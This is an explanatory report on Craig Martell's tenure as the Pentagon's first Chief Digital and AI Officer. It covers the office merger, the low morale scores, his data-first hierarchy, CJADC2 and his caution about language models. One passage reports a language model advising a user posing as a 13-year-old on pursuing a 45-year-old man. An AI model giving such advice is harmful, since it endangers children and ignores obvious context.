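# Craig Martell as the Pentagon's First Chief Digital and AI Officer, 2022–2024

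## What job was Martell given, and how did he run the new office?

Craig Martell, an American computer scientist, headed the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) from June 2022 to spring 2024. He was its first permanent chief, after an acting chief had run the office for its first four months. The office is part of the Pentagon's central civilian staff and is meant to get the armed services, the military commands and the department's own administration to use data, statistical analysis and AI. Officials use "CDAO" for both the office and its chief.

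Martell came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he led work on machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. He had taught at a military graduate school but had never worked in the Pentagon's bureaucracy.

### Four organisations become one

Before 2022, several Pentagon offices worked on data and AI, and outsiders struggled to tell which was responsible for what. Defense One (2021) reported that the offices' mission statements and guidance had confused contractors and the department's own branches for years, and expected a merger to reduce confusion over who "owns" the department's AI vision. FCW's *DOD debuts office to help it 'move faster' on AI* (2022) reported that officials also wanted a single organisation to follow data from capture to its use in advanced analysis.

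Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense and the department's second-ranking official, ordered the change on 8 December 2021. She wrote that the existing offices had made progress but that the department needed "stronger alignment and synchronization". The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), her memo opening the office, includes the order as an attachment.

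The CDAO combined four bodies. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, was the department's existing AI office and had its own authority to buy technology. Federal News Network described the Defense Digital Service as a team of 50 to 60 people that brought in technologists from outside government for temporary tours on high-profile problems. The Chief Data Officer's office handled data policy. The Advana office ran the shared platform for storing and analysing data from across the department, and came from the staff of the comptroller, who manages the department's money.

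A 2019 defence law required the Chief Data Officer to report through the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks and computing. Hicks could move the data officer's staff into the CDAO, but the data officer still had to report through the chief information officer until Congress changed that requirement.

The office began initial operations on 1 February 2022 with John Sherman, the chief information officer, as its acting chief. The Pentagon announced Martell's appointment on 25 April and declared the office fully operational on 1 June. Martell started a few days later. Sherman said at a symposium on 8 June that Martell was three days into the job, according to the 960th Cyberspace Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit.

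So the office reached "full operation" without its permanent chief and with much of the reorganisation unfinished. Margaret Palmieri, the deputy chief, told a House subcommittee that May that her colleagues were reviewing more than 40 founding documents that mentioned the old organisations or duties now passing to the new one. They had also found about 21 working groups with some oversight of the same issues and had begun to reduce the number. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records the hearing, at which the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, pointed out that most of the new chief's duties had previously belonged to the chief information officer. He wanted a clear division between the two roles.

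Hicks had divided responsibilities among the three offices on paper. Under the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), the chief information officer kept cybersecurity, cloud computing and networks. The under secretary for research kept early technology development, up to component prototypes, and the CDAO took the lead once a prototype was ready for trial in real operations.

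### Overseeing and delivering

Martell set out the office's five functions for Congress in March 2023, in the CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023):

1. Lead the department's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI.
2. Break down institutional barriers to their adoption.
3. Create digital infrastructure and services with which other parts of the department can build their own tools.
4. Choose digital and AI tools that have already proved themselves and spread them more widely.
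5. Send digital specialists quickly to crises and unexpected problems.

These duties fall into two rather different jobs. The first is headquarters work: writing strategy, clearing barriers, issuing guidance and checking what others do. The second is delivery, which includes building infrastructure, spreading tools and sending out specialists. Delivery requires engineers and contracts, and somebody has to answer for whether the software works. Martell made the same distinction at a March 2024 hearing, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). He further divided delivery into finished applications that reach users quickly and platforms on which people closer to a problem can build for themselves.

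The Pentagon merged these organisations because the Chief Data Officer's office brought policy, while the Defense Digital Service and Advana brought people who built software. Martell therefore had to run both a regulator and a software supplier in one office.

### Why Hicks chose an outsider

Hicks wanted the Pentagon to develop and field AI faster, and she praised Martell's "cutting-edge industry experience" in the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*. Sherman had said the new chief's job was to "raise the waterline" for AI across the services and commands, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon hires first chief digital and AI officer from Lyft*.

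Martell had been a tenured professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, where he specialised in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. He then moved to LinkedIn, where in May 2018 he announced its AI Academy, a training programme meant to ease a shortage of skilled staff (SiliconANGLE, *With new training academy, LinkedIn aims to overcome AI skills shortage*, 2018). The academy began with engineers, product managers and executives, and offered four levels of classes. According to GeekWire, graduates were supposed to know which problems AI can and cannot solve. Martell went on to lead machine learning at Dropbox, and then at Lyft for just over two years.

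The academy is probably the closest match to the Pentagon job, since there too a small central group tried to make a much larger organisation competent in AI. But Hicks did not name the academy in her announcement, and the reasons she gave were about speed.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Lyft exec Craig Martell tapped as Pentagon's AI chief*, Martell said industry had taught him to drop what was failing and try something else, but he acknowledged that he did not yet know "what levers to pull" in the Pentagon. Palmieri, who had founded the Navy's Digital Warfare Office and had more than a decade in the department, made up for some of that inexperience. Martell took a pay cut to join. He expected the work to be "arduous" and said he was doing it for the mission, as Demarest (2022) reported in *Why Martell left Lyft for Pentagon's top AI job*.

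### Running the merger

Martell took over an organisation of about 250 people, more than half of them technical. The Pentagon had asked Congress for $600 million to fund it in the 2023 fiscal year. He planned to identify the office's most important customers and work out what was wrong with their people, processes and tools, which he thought might take three to six months. He wanted the customers to set the agenda. That first survey of the department led to what he called a hierarchy of needs, with good data at the bottom, analytics above it and AI on top.

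Palmieri compared the exercise to a corporate merger. Breaking Defense reported that staff from the CDAO's four parts would remain but be spread across the new structure instead of staying in separate divisions. Senior posts went to people from the old organisations. For example, Katie Olsen of the Defense Digital Service took charge of digital services, and Greg Little, who had led the Advana programme, took charge of enterprise capabilities.

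Early on, Martell also disagreed with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive and an influential Pentagon adviser, about who should write the software. Schmidt told him to rely on the government's own programmers and very small firms, and warned against starting with a fully private approach. Martell doubted that the government could hire enough coders, and preferred to bring companies in to sit beside his staff and work through each version of a product with them.

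Some of the newcomers had reason to feel that their side had won, though the staff as a whole were less cheerful. When a new leader took over the Defense Digital Service, the first thing Martell told that person was "The rebels won", according to the service's own account.

### The 2023 staff survey

In 2023 the CDAO took part for the first time in the Defense Department's annual "pulse survey" of its employees. Nearly the whole workforce responded, along with some contractors. The office turned the answers into net promoter scores, which companies use to measure customer and employee sentiment. The score is the percentage of positive responses minus the percentage of negative ones, so it can range from -100 to 100. The staff gave their leaders a score of -17.

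The figures come from slides for a staff meeting on 10 May 2023, which a reporter obtained for DefenseScoop's *CDAO leadership responds to extremely low rating from personnel*:

| Category | CDAO | Department average |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | -17 | 25 |
| Engagement | 27 | 55 |
| Culture | 49 | 61 |
| Enablement | 56 | 54 |

The leadership score was the only negative score in any category across the department. It was based on questions about how well communication flowed and whether leaders acted early on problems. Employees also said they largely did not feel empowered. Yet the office's overall score was 27, and it scored slightly above average on enablement, so the dissatisfaction was mainly with leadership.

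Martell pointed to the merger of four dissimilar organisations, turnover among leaders and staff, and the need to fill posts and settle on a structure. His action plan began with the meeting on 10 May and an hour of questions and answers. He promised training for supervisors and executives, updates to the workforce every two weeks, more small-group meetings and a summer gathering on the office's culture. The CDAO would also survey its staff three times a year.

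That did not satisfy Congress. On 12 June, Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, who led the House subcommittee that oversaw Martell's office, wrote to him. They told him that his team had to "empower staff, lead by example" to keep talented people, and that the results suggested it was not doing so. They also claimed in the letter, which WisPolitics published in full in *U.S. Reps. Gallagher, Khanna* (2023), that the CDAO had the lowest scores in the entire department. That cannot be true of every category, given the enablement result, but they were right that no other component had scored negatively.

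Gallagher and Khanna, who oversaw the office in Congress, asked for a briefing by 30 June on a lasting organisational structure, clear roles for the office's parts, and better communication between leaders and staff. The first two topics were more about organisation than morale, and the request came a year after the office had declared itself fully operational. A spokesperson did not immediately confirm that Martell would give the briefing, according to DefenseScoop's *Bipartisan lawmakers seek briefing on CDAO's efforts to address low workforce morale*.

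Gallagher raised the survey again at the March 2024 hearing, shortly before Martell left. Martell answered that the merger had broken many expectations, because he had turned down particular projects people wanted to pursue in favour of work with economies of scale, which was "going to upset some people". He also conceded that the office had at first put execution ahead of communication with its staff, and added, "I own that." This was a more useful answer than the one he gave in 2023. Putting execution first was his choice, but any merger of this kind would have caused friction, and the survey cannot separate that friction from the effects of his management.

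Martell told Gallagher that new survey results were due the following month and that he was confident they would "say good things". The Pentagon does not appear to have published them, so there is no public evidence that morale recovered. C4ISRNET's *Martell, Lyft exec turned Pentagon AI boss, leaving job in April* (2024) reported his departure statement, in which he listed the right organisational structure among the things he had come to create and had achieved.

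### What the centre should decide

Martell thought a central office could never build all of the department's AI, because it would produce only a few one-off products and would be separated from the people who understood each problem. He wanted the office to take on a few very large tasks and otherwise supply policy, good practice and shared tools. One such tool was a service for labelling data, the slow work in which people mark examples of what they want a model to detect. Most teams in the field would not know how to set that up themselves.

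Representative Morgan Luttrell tested this view at the 2024 hearing. The CDAO was building the software layer that would carry data for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to share information among US services, commands and allies so that commanders can decide faster. Luttrell thought the job probably needed the power to give orders to the services as well as coordinate them, and asked what would happen if the chief had it.

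"I am not a fan of that," Martell replied. He argued that the services knew their own problems best and that solutions imposed from the centre would be one-size-fits-all. But he thought somebody did need authority over the interfaces, the points where data passes down into a service or up out of it.

Martell also preferred to build the technical connection before settling the policy. He gave the example of sharing data between activities governed by Title 10 and Title 50, the parts of US law that cover the military and intelligence. He said nobody could work out every rule in advance, but once data began to flow, officials could deal with the question for a particular piece of data.

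There is a good case for this, because a rule about one dataset is easier to agree on than a rule about all of them, and services are more likely to use tools they helped to shape. The weakness is that a service may not act. Langevin warned in 2022 that efforts by the secretary of defense's staff can quickly stall unless the services match them, and that the new chief had no natural counterparts in the services.

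This difficulty arose when Representative Seth Moulton complained that the military was throwing away data from many F-35 fighter missions for lack of storage, and asked Martell, the Pentagon's senior data official, when this would stop. Martell said he lacked the expertise to answer, and later deferred in writing to the F-35 programme's own chief data officer in the Air Force. This was consistent with his principles, but it left Moulton without a timeline.

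The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, published *Building a DoD Data Economy* in January 2024 after speaking to almost 100 data leaders. The board credited the CDAO with important efforts but called the office "beset with challenges". It wanted the chief to be "properly postured, consistently resourced, physically present", with measurable goals. It also wanted the services' own data and AI chiefs to report directly to their service's leaders, and senior officials to hold each part of the department to account. This was more pressure from above than Martell thought wise, although a stronger data chief inside each service would also have suited his approach.

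Martell's formal powers were limited. Hicks had given the chief access to all of the department's data, authority to buy technology and the right to request waivers from department rules. When Luttrell asked for the legal basis of the CJADC2 work, Martell cited Hicks's February 2022 memo, in which she told the office to create infrastructure that would "support" other components. Hicks had also ordered a draft charter by 1 June 2022, but the final version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect only on 18 November 2024, seven months after Martell left. It lets the chief make policy for the whole department, but the chief must still go through the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to assign duties to officials in their departments.

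## Why did he put data before AI, and what did that produce?

After his first survey of the department, Martell concluded that many offices asking for AI did not need it yet. He said in December 2022 that managers did not know what their own data contained and hoped for "magical pixie dust called AI" to reveal it, according to Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI 'pixie dust'*. He expected that wish to fade once people could see the value of the data they already had, and the hierarchy of needs was his plan for helping them see it.

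### The layers

He described it to Congress in March 2023, at a hearing transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024). From the bottom up, it ran:

1. Enablers, meaning talent, culture and leadership, together with the storage, security and computing that the chief information officer supplied.
2. Quality data, which he called the top priority.
3. Analytics and metrics, with which leaders can see what they own and how well they are doing.
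4. AI, and especially the "scaffolding" of shared tools and services that other people need to build it.

A year later he gave Congress a shorter version that started with the data, but the office was still working on the enablers. It worked with the chief information officer's staff to define ten new kinds of data and AI jobs. Martell thought specialists posted singly would be alone, "and no one wants that job", so the office also planned a trial "digital corps" whose members would work across the department but be managed as one group.

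Contracting was the other obstacle. Martell was surprised that the department would write its requirements and receive a product five years later, after the world had changed. The office opened an online marketplace, Tradewinds, where companies could present their products in short videos. The CDAO told Congress in March 2024 that companies had made 419 submissions, of which 119 qualified for a contract and 13 had won one. Martell said many of the office's contracts with small and non-traditional firms took 30 to 60 days.

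### "Statistics at scale"

The case for this order rests on Martell's view of AI. "AI is statistics at scale," he said at the March 2024 hearing, which the House Armed Services Committee published. "You measure the past to predict the future." Software of this kind finds patterns in records of past events and applies them to new cases. If the records are missing or wrong, it can't learn reliable patterns, so data has to come first. Metrics come next because a prediction is only useful if somebody checks it against what happened, and an office that has never measured its own results has nothing to check against.

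His second argument was about China. Representative Matt Gaetz suggested in 2023 that the United States first had to catch up with China. Martell did not think the country was behind in algorithms or talent, and said most algorithms had become commodities anybody could obtain. But China was "doubling down" on high-quality data, and he wanted the Pentagon to do the same. If both sides can get the same algorithms, the side with better data should end up with better models.

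Military commanders also wanted the lower layers. Their top request in Martell's first year was better analytics and dashboards, according to the CDAO's 2023 statement.

The data scientist Monica Rogati had set out a similar idea in a 2017 essay, "The AI Hierarchy of Needs", with a pyramid that rises from collecting data, through storing, cleaning and labelling it, to AI at the top. Her layers are stages of engineering work, while Martell's are broader, and he gave more weight to the metrics leaders use to run an organisation. He did not credit her in his testimony. He said he had taken best practice from Silicon Valley and tested his view on colleagues there, so it is unclear whether he drew on her essay.

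In 2023, Representative Morgan Luttrell objected that the Pentagon's data would never be clean and that a war might start before the department could fix it. Martell agreed that the department would have to act on dirty data in the meantime. Under his rule of "no new bad", new systems should handle data properly from the start, while officials fixed old ones as their contracts came up for renewal. He called the hierarchy "logical" and said he would work on all the layers at once.

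He said more bluntly in November 2023 that without high-quality data, AI "is a fool's errand", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy* reported. The two positions are consistent if data has to come before AI within each project separately. A tool for predicting aircraft repairs needs good maintenance records, but it can go ahead while the personnel files are still disorganized. The drawback is that somebody then has to decide for each project whether its data is good enough.

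### What counts as good data

Martell adopted the department's existing definition of usable data, which listed seven attributes in its 2020 data strategy. The meanings below come from his 2023 statement, and the questions are shortened from the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023).

| Attribute | Meaning | Question for the data's owner |
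|---|---|---|
| Visible | Users can locate the data | Can authorised users discover that it exists? |
| Accessible | Users can retrieve it | Can they get it when they need it? |
| Understandable | Users can recognise its content and context | Do its labels and format suit large-scale analysis? |
| Linked | Users can follow relationships between records | Is it needlessly cut off from other sources? |
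| Trustworthy | Users can rely on it for decisions | Does it need more checking first? |
| Interoperable | Users and producers represent it in the same way | Can systems exchange it without spoiling it? |
| Secure | Users know it is safe from misuse and tampering | Is it safe in storage, in transit and in use? |

Most items on the first checklist are about getting and using data. A parts inventory could be easy to find, open and link while half its entries were wrong. The 2023 strategy therefore has a second checklist that includes accuracy, completeness and timeliness.

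Martell's definition was shorter, and he added that somebody has to own the data, which neither list states outright. He explained why in May 2023 at a conference held by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Data should be a product, he said, with customers whose needs vary and sometimes conflict, and an owner responsible for making those customers successful. Suppose a logistics office keeps records of spare parts. Planners want them updated every hour, while auditors want a fixed copy from the end of the year. As the product's owner, the office would have to find a way to serve both groups, rather than just guard the records and refuse their requests.

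AFCEA's *Quality Data and Validation Are Critical for AI* reports that he contrasted this with treating data as an asset, which he called "problematic" because people protect assets and keep others away from them. Two months earlier, his written statement to Congress had committed the department to treating data "as a strategic asset", directly after a paragraph on managing data as a product. The contradiction is mostly verbal, because "asset" meant something valuable for the whole department to use in the statement and something to hoard in the speech. Still, an official who wanted to keep a dataset private could have quoted the statement to justify it.

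### What happens to a model in a war

Even good data has to be updated, because the conditions it describes change. Martell told Congress that a model trained before a conflict would start to degrade once the fighting began.

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a model to find military trucks in drone footage, using pictures from peacetime exercises. In a final test on new pictures, it finds 92 of 100 trucks. Then a war starts, and crews hang nets over their trucks, drive at night and park among burnt-out vehicles. The software has not changed, but the trucks no longer look like the ones in its training pictures.

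The team has to keep testing to notice this. Each week, people mark every truck they can find in a random sample of new footage and compare their marks with the model's. If the model finds only 61 of 100 trucks, down from 92, the drop is far too large to be chance, and the team should retrain the model on the new footage and test it again before relying on it.

The sample must include footage in which the model detected nothing. If analysts check only the trucks it flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the trucks it missed. The model could then look reliable even if it missed a third of the enemy's vehicles.

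The office had faced a milder version of the problem. Its Smart Sensor project put object-detecting software on an MQ-9 Reaper drone, and the team had to quickly retrain the system to work at sea instead of on land for a deployment in the Pacific. The CDAO called the deployment extremely useful but acknowledged that some objectives needed more work.

Martell said that companies had begun to tackle monitoring only five to ten years earlier and that the government was behind them. Officials shipped a model and kept believing in it. He wanted contracts to require monitoring and models to come with the means to do it. "I wish we had gotten further on that," he told the committee three weeks before he left, and he called it his biggest charge to his successor, Radha Plumb. By his own reasoning, the gap was serious, because without monitoring no one would learn that the old data no longer described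 the world.

### Advana and the dashboards

The office had more results to report in the two middle layers. Advana, the shared data platform, drew on over 390 sources of data in 2023. It had more than 31,000 users in March 2023 and more than 100,000 a year later. The platform spread quickly by that count, but user figures do not measure how often people opened it or how it changed their decisions, and Martell did not define a user in his statements.

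The CDAO also claimed in 2023 that Advana had saved the department more than $11 billion through "improved auditability". The statement includes no calculation or time period for that figure, so it is unclear whether the department avoided spending the money or whether better accounts helped it find money it could use elsewhere.

According to the same account, Advana had improved the department's response to crises, including its aid to Ukraine. Three months earlier, Nextgov had reported a complaint from the department's inspector general that the aid was harder to monitor because officials were not using Advana to track weapons shipments. Both can be true, since a platform may help with budgets and stock levels without being used to track each shipment. The soldiers sending the weapons were in a hurry, and entering data added to their work. Martell wanted to work out how to fit such a platform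 into a fast operation before the "next Ukraine".

In July 2023, Hicks ordered the responsible offices to update their priority metrics. By the end of September, 105 of the 119 had a current value calculated from data. This was progress because nobody can tell that a target has slipped without a current number, though the count doesn't show whether the values were good or the department was meeting its targets. Martell said that Hicks now had a dashboard for each senior official at their monthly meetings.

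He was less exact about his own performance. When Gallagher asked in 2023 how Congress should judge him, Martell said it should measure outcomes rather than count meetings or dollars. He suggested measuring how quickly people could put a new tool to use and how much decision-making in each command relied on data. When Gallagher asked again in March 2024, Martell pointed to a "massive increase in demand for getting it right", which indicates interest in his work rather than its outcomes, and gave no figures for the measures he had proposed. The committee went into closed session after both hearings, so he may have supplied some there.

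### Moving data between commands

CJADC2 was the hardest test of the data-first approach, because the data belonged to many organisations that had never planned to share it. Analysts in a typical operations centre read data from several screens and retype it into another system, a practice known as "swivel chair" analysis. Martell wanted the data to move between systems automatically.

Martell did this through the data integration layer, which consisted mainly of a catalogue and a set of application programming interfaces (APIs). Developers could use the catalogue to look up what data existed and what it meant. The APIs gave programs a standard way to request data from one another. For example, a developer could find a source of ship positions in the catalogue, read its description, and have an application fetch the positions through an API. The data could stay in its owner's system.

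For the 2024 fiscal year, the office asked Congress for about $54 million for this layer, $127.5 million for applications that commands would use on top of it, and $44 million for the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). These experiments brought commands together about every 90 days to test the links on real networks with live data. Data owners and software engineers sat in the room with military staff. When the staff needed something new, the owners looked for the data, the engineers changed the software, and the staff had the result within days.

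The office held four of these events in 2023. At the last, GIDE 8, the department declared a "minimum viable capability" for the Joint Staff and the commands to coordinate operations across regions. The phrase comes from the software industry, where a minimum viable product is the first version good enough to use, so the declaration meant that a first working version existed. Martell said the commands kept the equipment and software afterwards. The CDAO did not say what test the capability had passed, and a system that serves a few headquarters in an exercise is still far from one that links all the services in a war.

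Gallagher pointed out that Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead in a conflict with China, had assembled its own Joint Fires Network because no CJADC2 system was ready. Martell replied that the network's underlying data came from his office, and that he had a team working with the command to find more. He acknowledged "some failures" in the latest experiment and offered to give the details in private.

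### Separating data from applications

The integration layer depended on contractors making their data available to other systems. Military suppliers often sell a complete system, from data storage to user interface, and the buyer cannot easily use the data elsewhere. Martell proposed to split such systems in two and create a market for each half. He compared this arrangement to word processing, where a person can open the same document with software from Google, Microsoft or another company.

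Martell said the data fundamentally belonged to the government, but he was willing to pay companies because they did a lot of work to make it usable. A contractor could sell rival developers access to the data, as long as it could not refuse them.

Gaetz immediately saw that a contractor might price its data so high that nobody else could afford to build on it. Martell did not answer him on price. When Moulton later asked about opening the data to AI companies, Martell said that contracts must specify the payment and how access would continue, which he called "a really big set of work". Gaetz's worry is strong because the data from a particular aircraft usually has one source. Several companies can compete to make an application, but competition will not hold down the price of the data it uses. The plan needs price terms in the original contract, before the department depends on the supplier.

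### The 2023 strategy

Martell's data-first approach became department policy in November 2023, when Hicks released the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. It replaced separate strategies for AI (2018) and data (2020). Hicks said the new strategy also reflected industry's advances in decentralized data management, according to Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* (2023).

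At its centre is Martell's hierarchy, drawn as a pyramid. The top layer is now "responsible AI", which means AI that the department has tested and that meets its ethical principles. Six goals support the pyramid:

- better management of data
- useful tools for both administration and combat
- fewer policy barriers
- shared infrastructure
- partnerships with industry and allies
- more digital talent

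The purpose is "decision advantage", which means making better decisions faster than an opponent. This covers everything from understanding a battlefield to running the department's business more efficiently.

The strategy reflects Martell's preference for leaving decisions to the people nearest the problem throughout. Each part of the department manages its own data as a product, and no central team is in charge of all of it. An office that needs software should first try to adopt something the department already has, then try to buy a product, and write its own only as a last resort. The main exception is AI development platforms. The strategy would centralise some of these because so few people have the skills to build safe systems.

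The strategy also makes the order of the layers less strict, as Martell had. A commander who wants an advanced prediction tool might get a simple dashboard first, and the data should improve as people use it. Maginative's *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption* reported that users would have to follow guidelines on labelling training data and monitoring models over time.

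The document makes few commitments. Each part of the department had 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying it out, and the CDAO was to review progress every year. The document left the measures of success to later guidance, which the CDAO would negotiate with everyone concerned.

### What the critics and auditors found

Gallagher opened the March 2024 hearing by telling Martell and two other officials that a year of work on AI, cybersecurity and software integration seemed to have made "little progress". Martell agreed that the work had to go faster. He described a "virtuous cycle" in which his office delivers something useful, people ask for more, and the office improves it.

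It was harder to answer Moulton's complaint about discarded F-35 data that way. Martell called such losses "exhaust" and expected people to start using the data as demand for good data rose. But the military cannot recover the record of a mission once it has deleted it, even if demand rises later. If AI learns from the past, deleting those records was a failure at the base of his hierarchy, and waiting for demand made it worse.

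Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the command-and-control work twice. *Battle Management* (2023), published seven months into Martell's tenure, described the department as still defining the effort. The fuller audit, *Defense Command and Control* (2025), ran from December 2022 to April 2025, so it covers most of his time in office and the year after it.

GAO found good results from the experiments. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said that data-sharing tools demonstrated at a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. GAO did not report how many of those targets were correct. The office also joined two large data systems, so that planners could immediately see whether a proposed operation would run into supply problems. They had previously gathered that information separately and combined it in documents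 and slides.

The criticism concerned the management of CJADC2 outside the experiments. The department had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or track its progress, and the services and commands were pursuing their own projects largely in isolation. Officials at several commands could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. Martell had told Congress in 2024 that nobody was confused any longer about what CJADC2 meant, "at least within our org", but GAO's interviews suggest that people elsewhere in the department still were.

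Teams were not sharing their lessons widely either, so one unit could spend months on a problem that another had solved. Officials from several organisations worried about depending on a single contractor's AI software, which the CDAO was using in its experiments. Martell had wanted many suppliers, but acknowledged in 2024 that most of the work so far had been with two companies, Palantir and Anduril. He planned to write requirements that would let others join.

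Some of the obstacles were outside his control. Command data is often highly classified, and neither the CDAO nor the team coordinating CJADC2 could change the rules on sharing it with allies.

GAO recommended that the department create a framework for judging investments, share lessons from experiments, and identify and tackle the main obstacles. The department fully accepted the last two recommendations. It accepted the first only in part, because it thought its existing process for managing groups of related programmes could serve as the framework once that process matured.

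Martell had told Luttrell that change would not come from "some large, a priori view" of how things should be, and the experiments gave him some support. But the officials GAO interviewed wanted meaningful, flexible guidance to help them tell which projects to put first, not a grand design.

The department's inspector general reached a similar finding on a narrower subject, the sharing of information with allies. *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation*, published in July 2025, examined one of the five lines of effort in the CJADC2 plan. The inspector general found progress, but also found that the Air Force was building the links between US commands and partner networks without clearly defined standards for a minimum viable release or for full operation.

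## What did he doubt about language models, and what did Task Force Lima do?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about six months after Martell took office. The chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. Such models are the best-known kind of generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Martell's academic field had been natural language processing, and he was wary of the new products from the start.

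At AFCEA's Baltimore conference in May 2023, Martell said of ChatGPT, "I'm scared to death." He feared what people might do with it, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon's AI Chief Is 'Scared to Death' of ChatGPT*. Others at the conference were more relaxed. The day before, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the agency responsible for the Pentagon's networks, had given a speech partly written by ChatGPT.

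On 11 August 2023 Martell spoke at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. In the abstract for his talk, *Shall we play a game?*, he complained that people increasingly treated language models as synonymous with AI, which he called a "dangerous detour". "I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks," he said, according to VentureBeat. Once testers knew how a model failed, officials could set "acceptability conditions", meaning how accurate it must be for a particular job, and companies would know what to build. The Defense Digital Service, by then part of his office, built a beginners' web app on hacking language models for the event.

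Martell sounded calmer at the March 2024 hearing. AI is "neither a panacea, nor is it a Pandora's box", he said, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He objected to treating AI as a single thing that wins wars for whoever has it, and wanted officials to judge each use separately. When Representative Richard McCormick raised concerns about Chinese AI in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, Martell agreed that particular uses by an adversary were worrying. He also thought the hype had come down over the previous year, which made him "very happy".

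### What he objected to

Martell's main complaint was that people trust fluent writing more than they should. He explained at DEF CON that a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Repeating this produces polished paragraphs, but nothing in the procedure requires them to be true. A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, reads as smoothly as a correct one. He said people are "duped by fluency" because they evolved to treat anything that speaks well as a reasoning being. AFCEA reported that in Baltimore he advised people to use ChatGPT only for fun unless they were willing to trace and validate its sources.

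He also said that the models did not understand context the way humans do. Defense One gave the example of Aza Raskin, who posed as a 13-year-old and got advice from a model on pursuing a 45-year-old man. An adult asked the same question would have recognised the danger at once.

Having users check a model's output does not prevent disinformation, because a propagandist wants the persuasive falsehood and the harm falls on the people who read it. Martell therefore asked the software vendors in Baltimore to work on detecting machine-written text as well as generating it.

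Martell was hardest on vendors. At the 2024 hearing, he said he got "extremely frustrated" with industry colleagues who pitched AI as magic. When he asked them what it was good for, he said, they had a few sensible uses they knew how to measure. He called the idea that AI would reason for people and let them do away with brains "just way-overhyped".

But he also told the same hearing that he was "very bullish" on the technology and that this was the most exciting time of his 30-year career to be an AI expert. In a television interview on 7 August 2023, which the CDAO's *Task Force Lima 101* (2023) quotes, he said he liked where the science was but did not think the products were ready.

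In a late 2023 interview for SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Martell named some uses of language models he would accept, all of which leave a way to catch mistakes before they do harm. Low-risk work might include first drafts, which a person will edit, and computer code, which a programmer has to compile. Finding information could also work if somebody could validate the facts.

### The cost of checking

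At DEF CON, Martell asked his audience how easily they could find the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of generated text. Hallucinations are hardest to find when the reader does not know the subject, which is often when people want a language model. He told Congress that the danger was the demand for AI that would let novices replace experts, and that AI would work best at "helping experts be better experts".

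A made-up example shows why. An officer has to write a two-page summary of the rules for storing a type of ammunition, with 20 facts that must be right. An experienced officer can check most of them from memory, at about a minute each. A newcomer has to find the right manual and read around each point, which takes eight minutes per fact. In the last column, the newcomer uses a model that links every statement to the paragraph it came from, so each check takes two minutes.

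| Minutes spent | Expert | Novice | Novice with linked sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing it unaided | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Prompting the model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking 20 facts | 20 | 160 | 40 |
| Correcting the draft | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Total with the model | 35 | 190 | 70 |

The expert saves 25 minutes, while the novice loses ten if he checks the draft. If he doesn't check it, he has a convincing draft after five minutes but no idea which parts are wrong. With linked sources, however, the novice gains more than the expert does. So the time it takes to check the output matters more than the user's rank or experience, and Martell's warning about novices is about output they cannot check.

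The consequences of a mistake matter too. Martell wanted "five nines" of correctness (99.999%, or one wrong answer in 100,000) for a soldier asking how to connect unfamiliar equipment, but not for the first draft of a memo.

Representative Matt Gaetz was unconvinced. He had read about an experiment in which ChatGPT acted as a military commander's assistant in the game *StarCraft II*, and said he saw many novices performing like experts once they had access to such models. Martell replied that he was "totally onboard" if there was an easy way to check the output. Models still hallucinated, and it was an open question whether they would ever stop.

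Gaetz had a good point, since a novice may well do work he could not do before if he can test the result, as a beginner can by running his program. It is harder to tell what a novice has gained when the result is a strategy paper, because the paper will look expert whether or not it is sound.

Gaetz also said he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to audit ChatGPT's hallucinations, and ChatGPT to audit Claude's. Martell did not respond to this, although he had called at DEF CON for ways to validate output automatically, according to The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military*. A second model can reduce the work of checking. If the first makes ten errors in 100 statements and the second catches eight, two remain, but the reader does not know which two. The second model will also catch fewer errors if both learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

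### Task Force Lima

Hicks created the task force on 10 August 2023, the day before the DEF CON talk. "Lima" stands for L in the military's spelling alphabet, as in large language model. Her memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the group to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. The group was to speed up promising projects, bring scattered efforts together, evaluate solutions, educate staff, and coordinate with allies, companies and universities.

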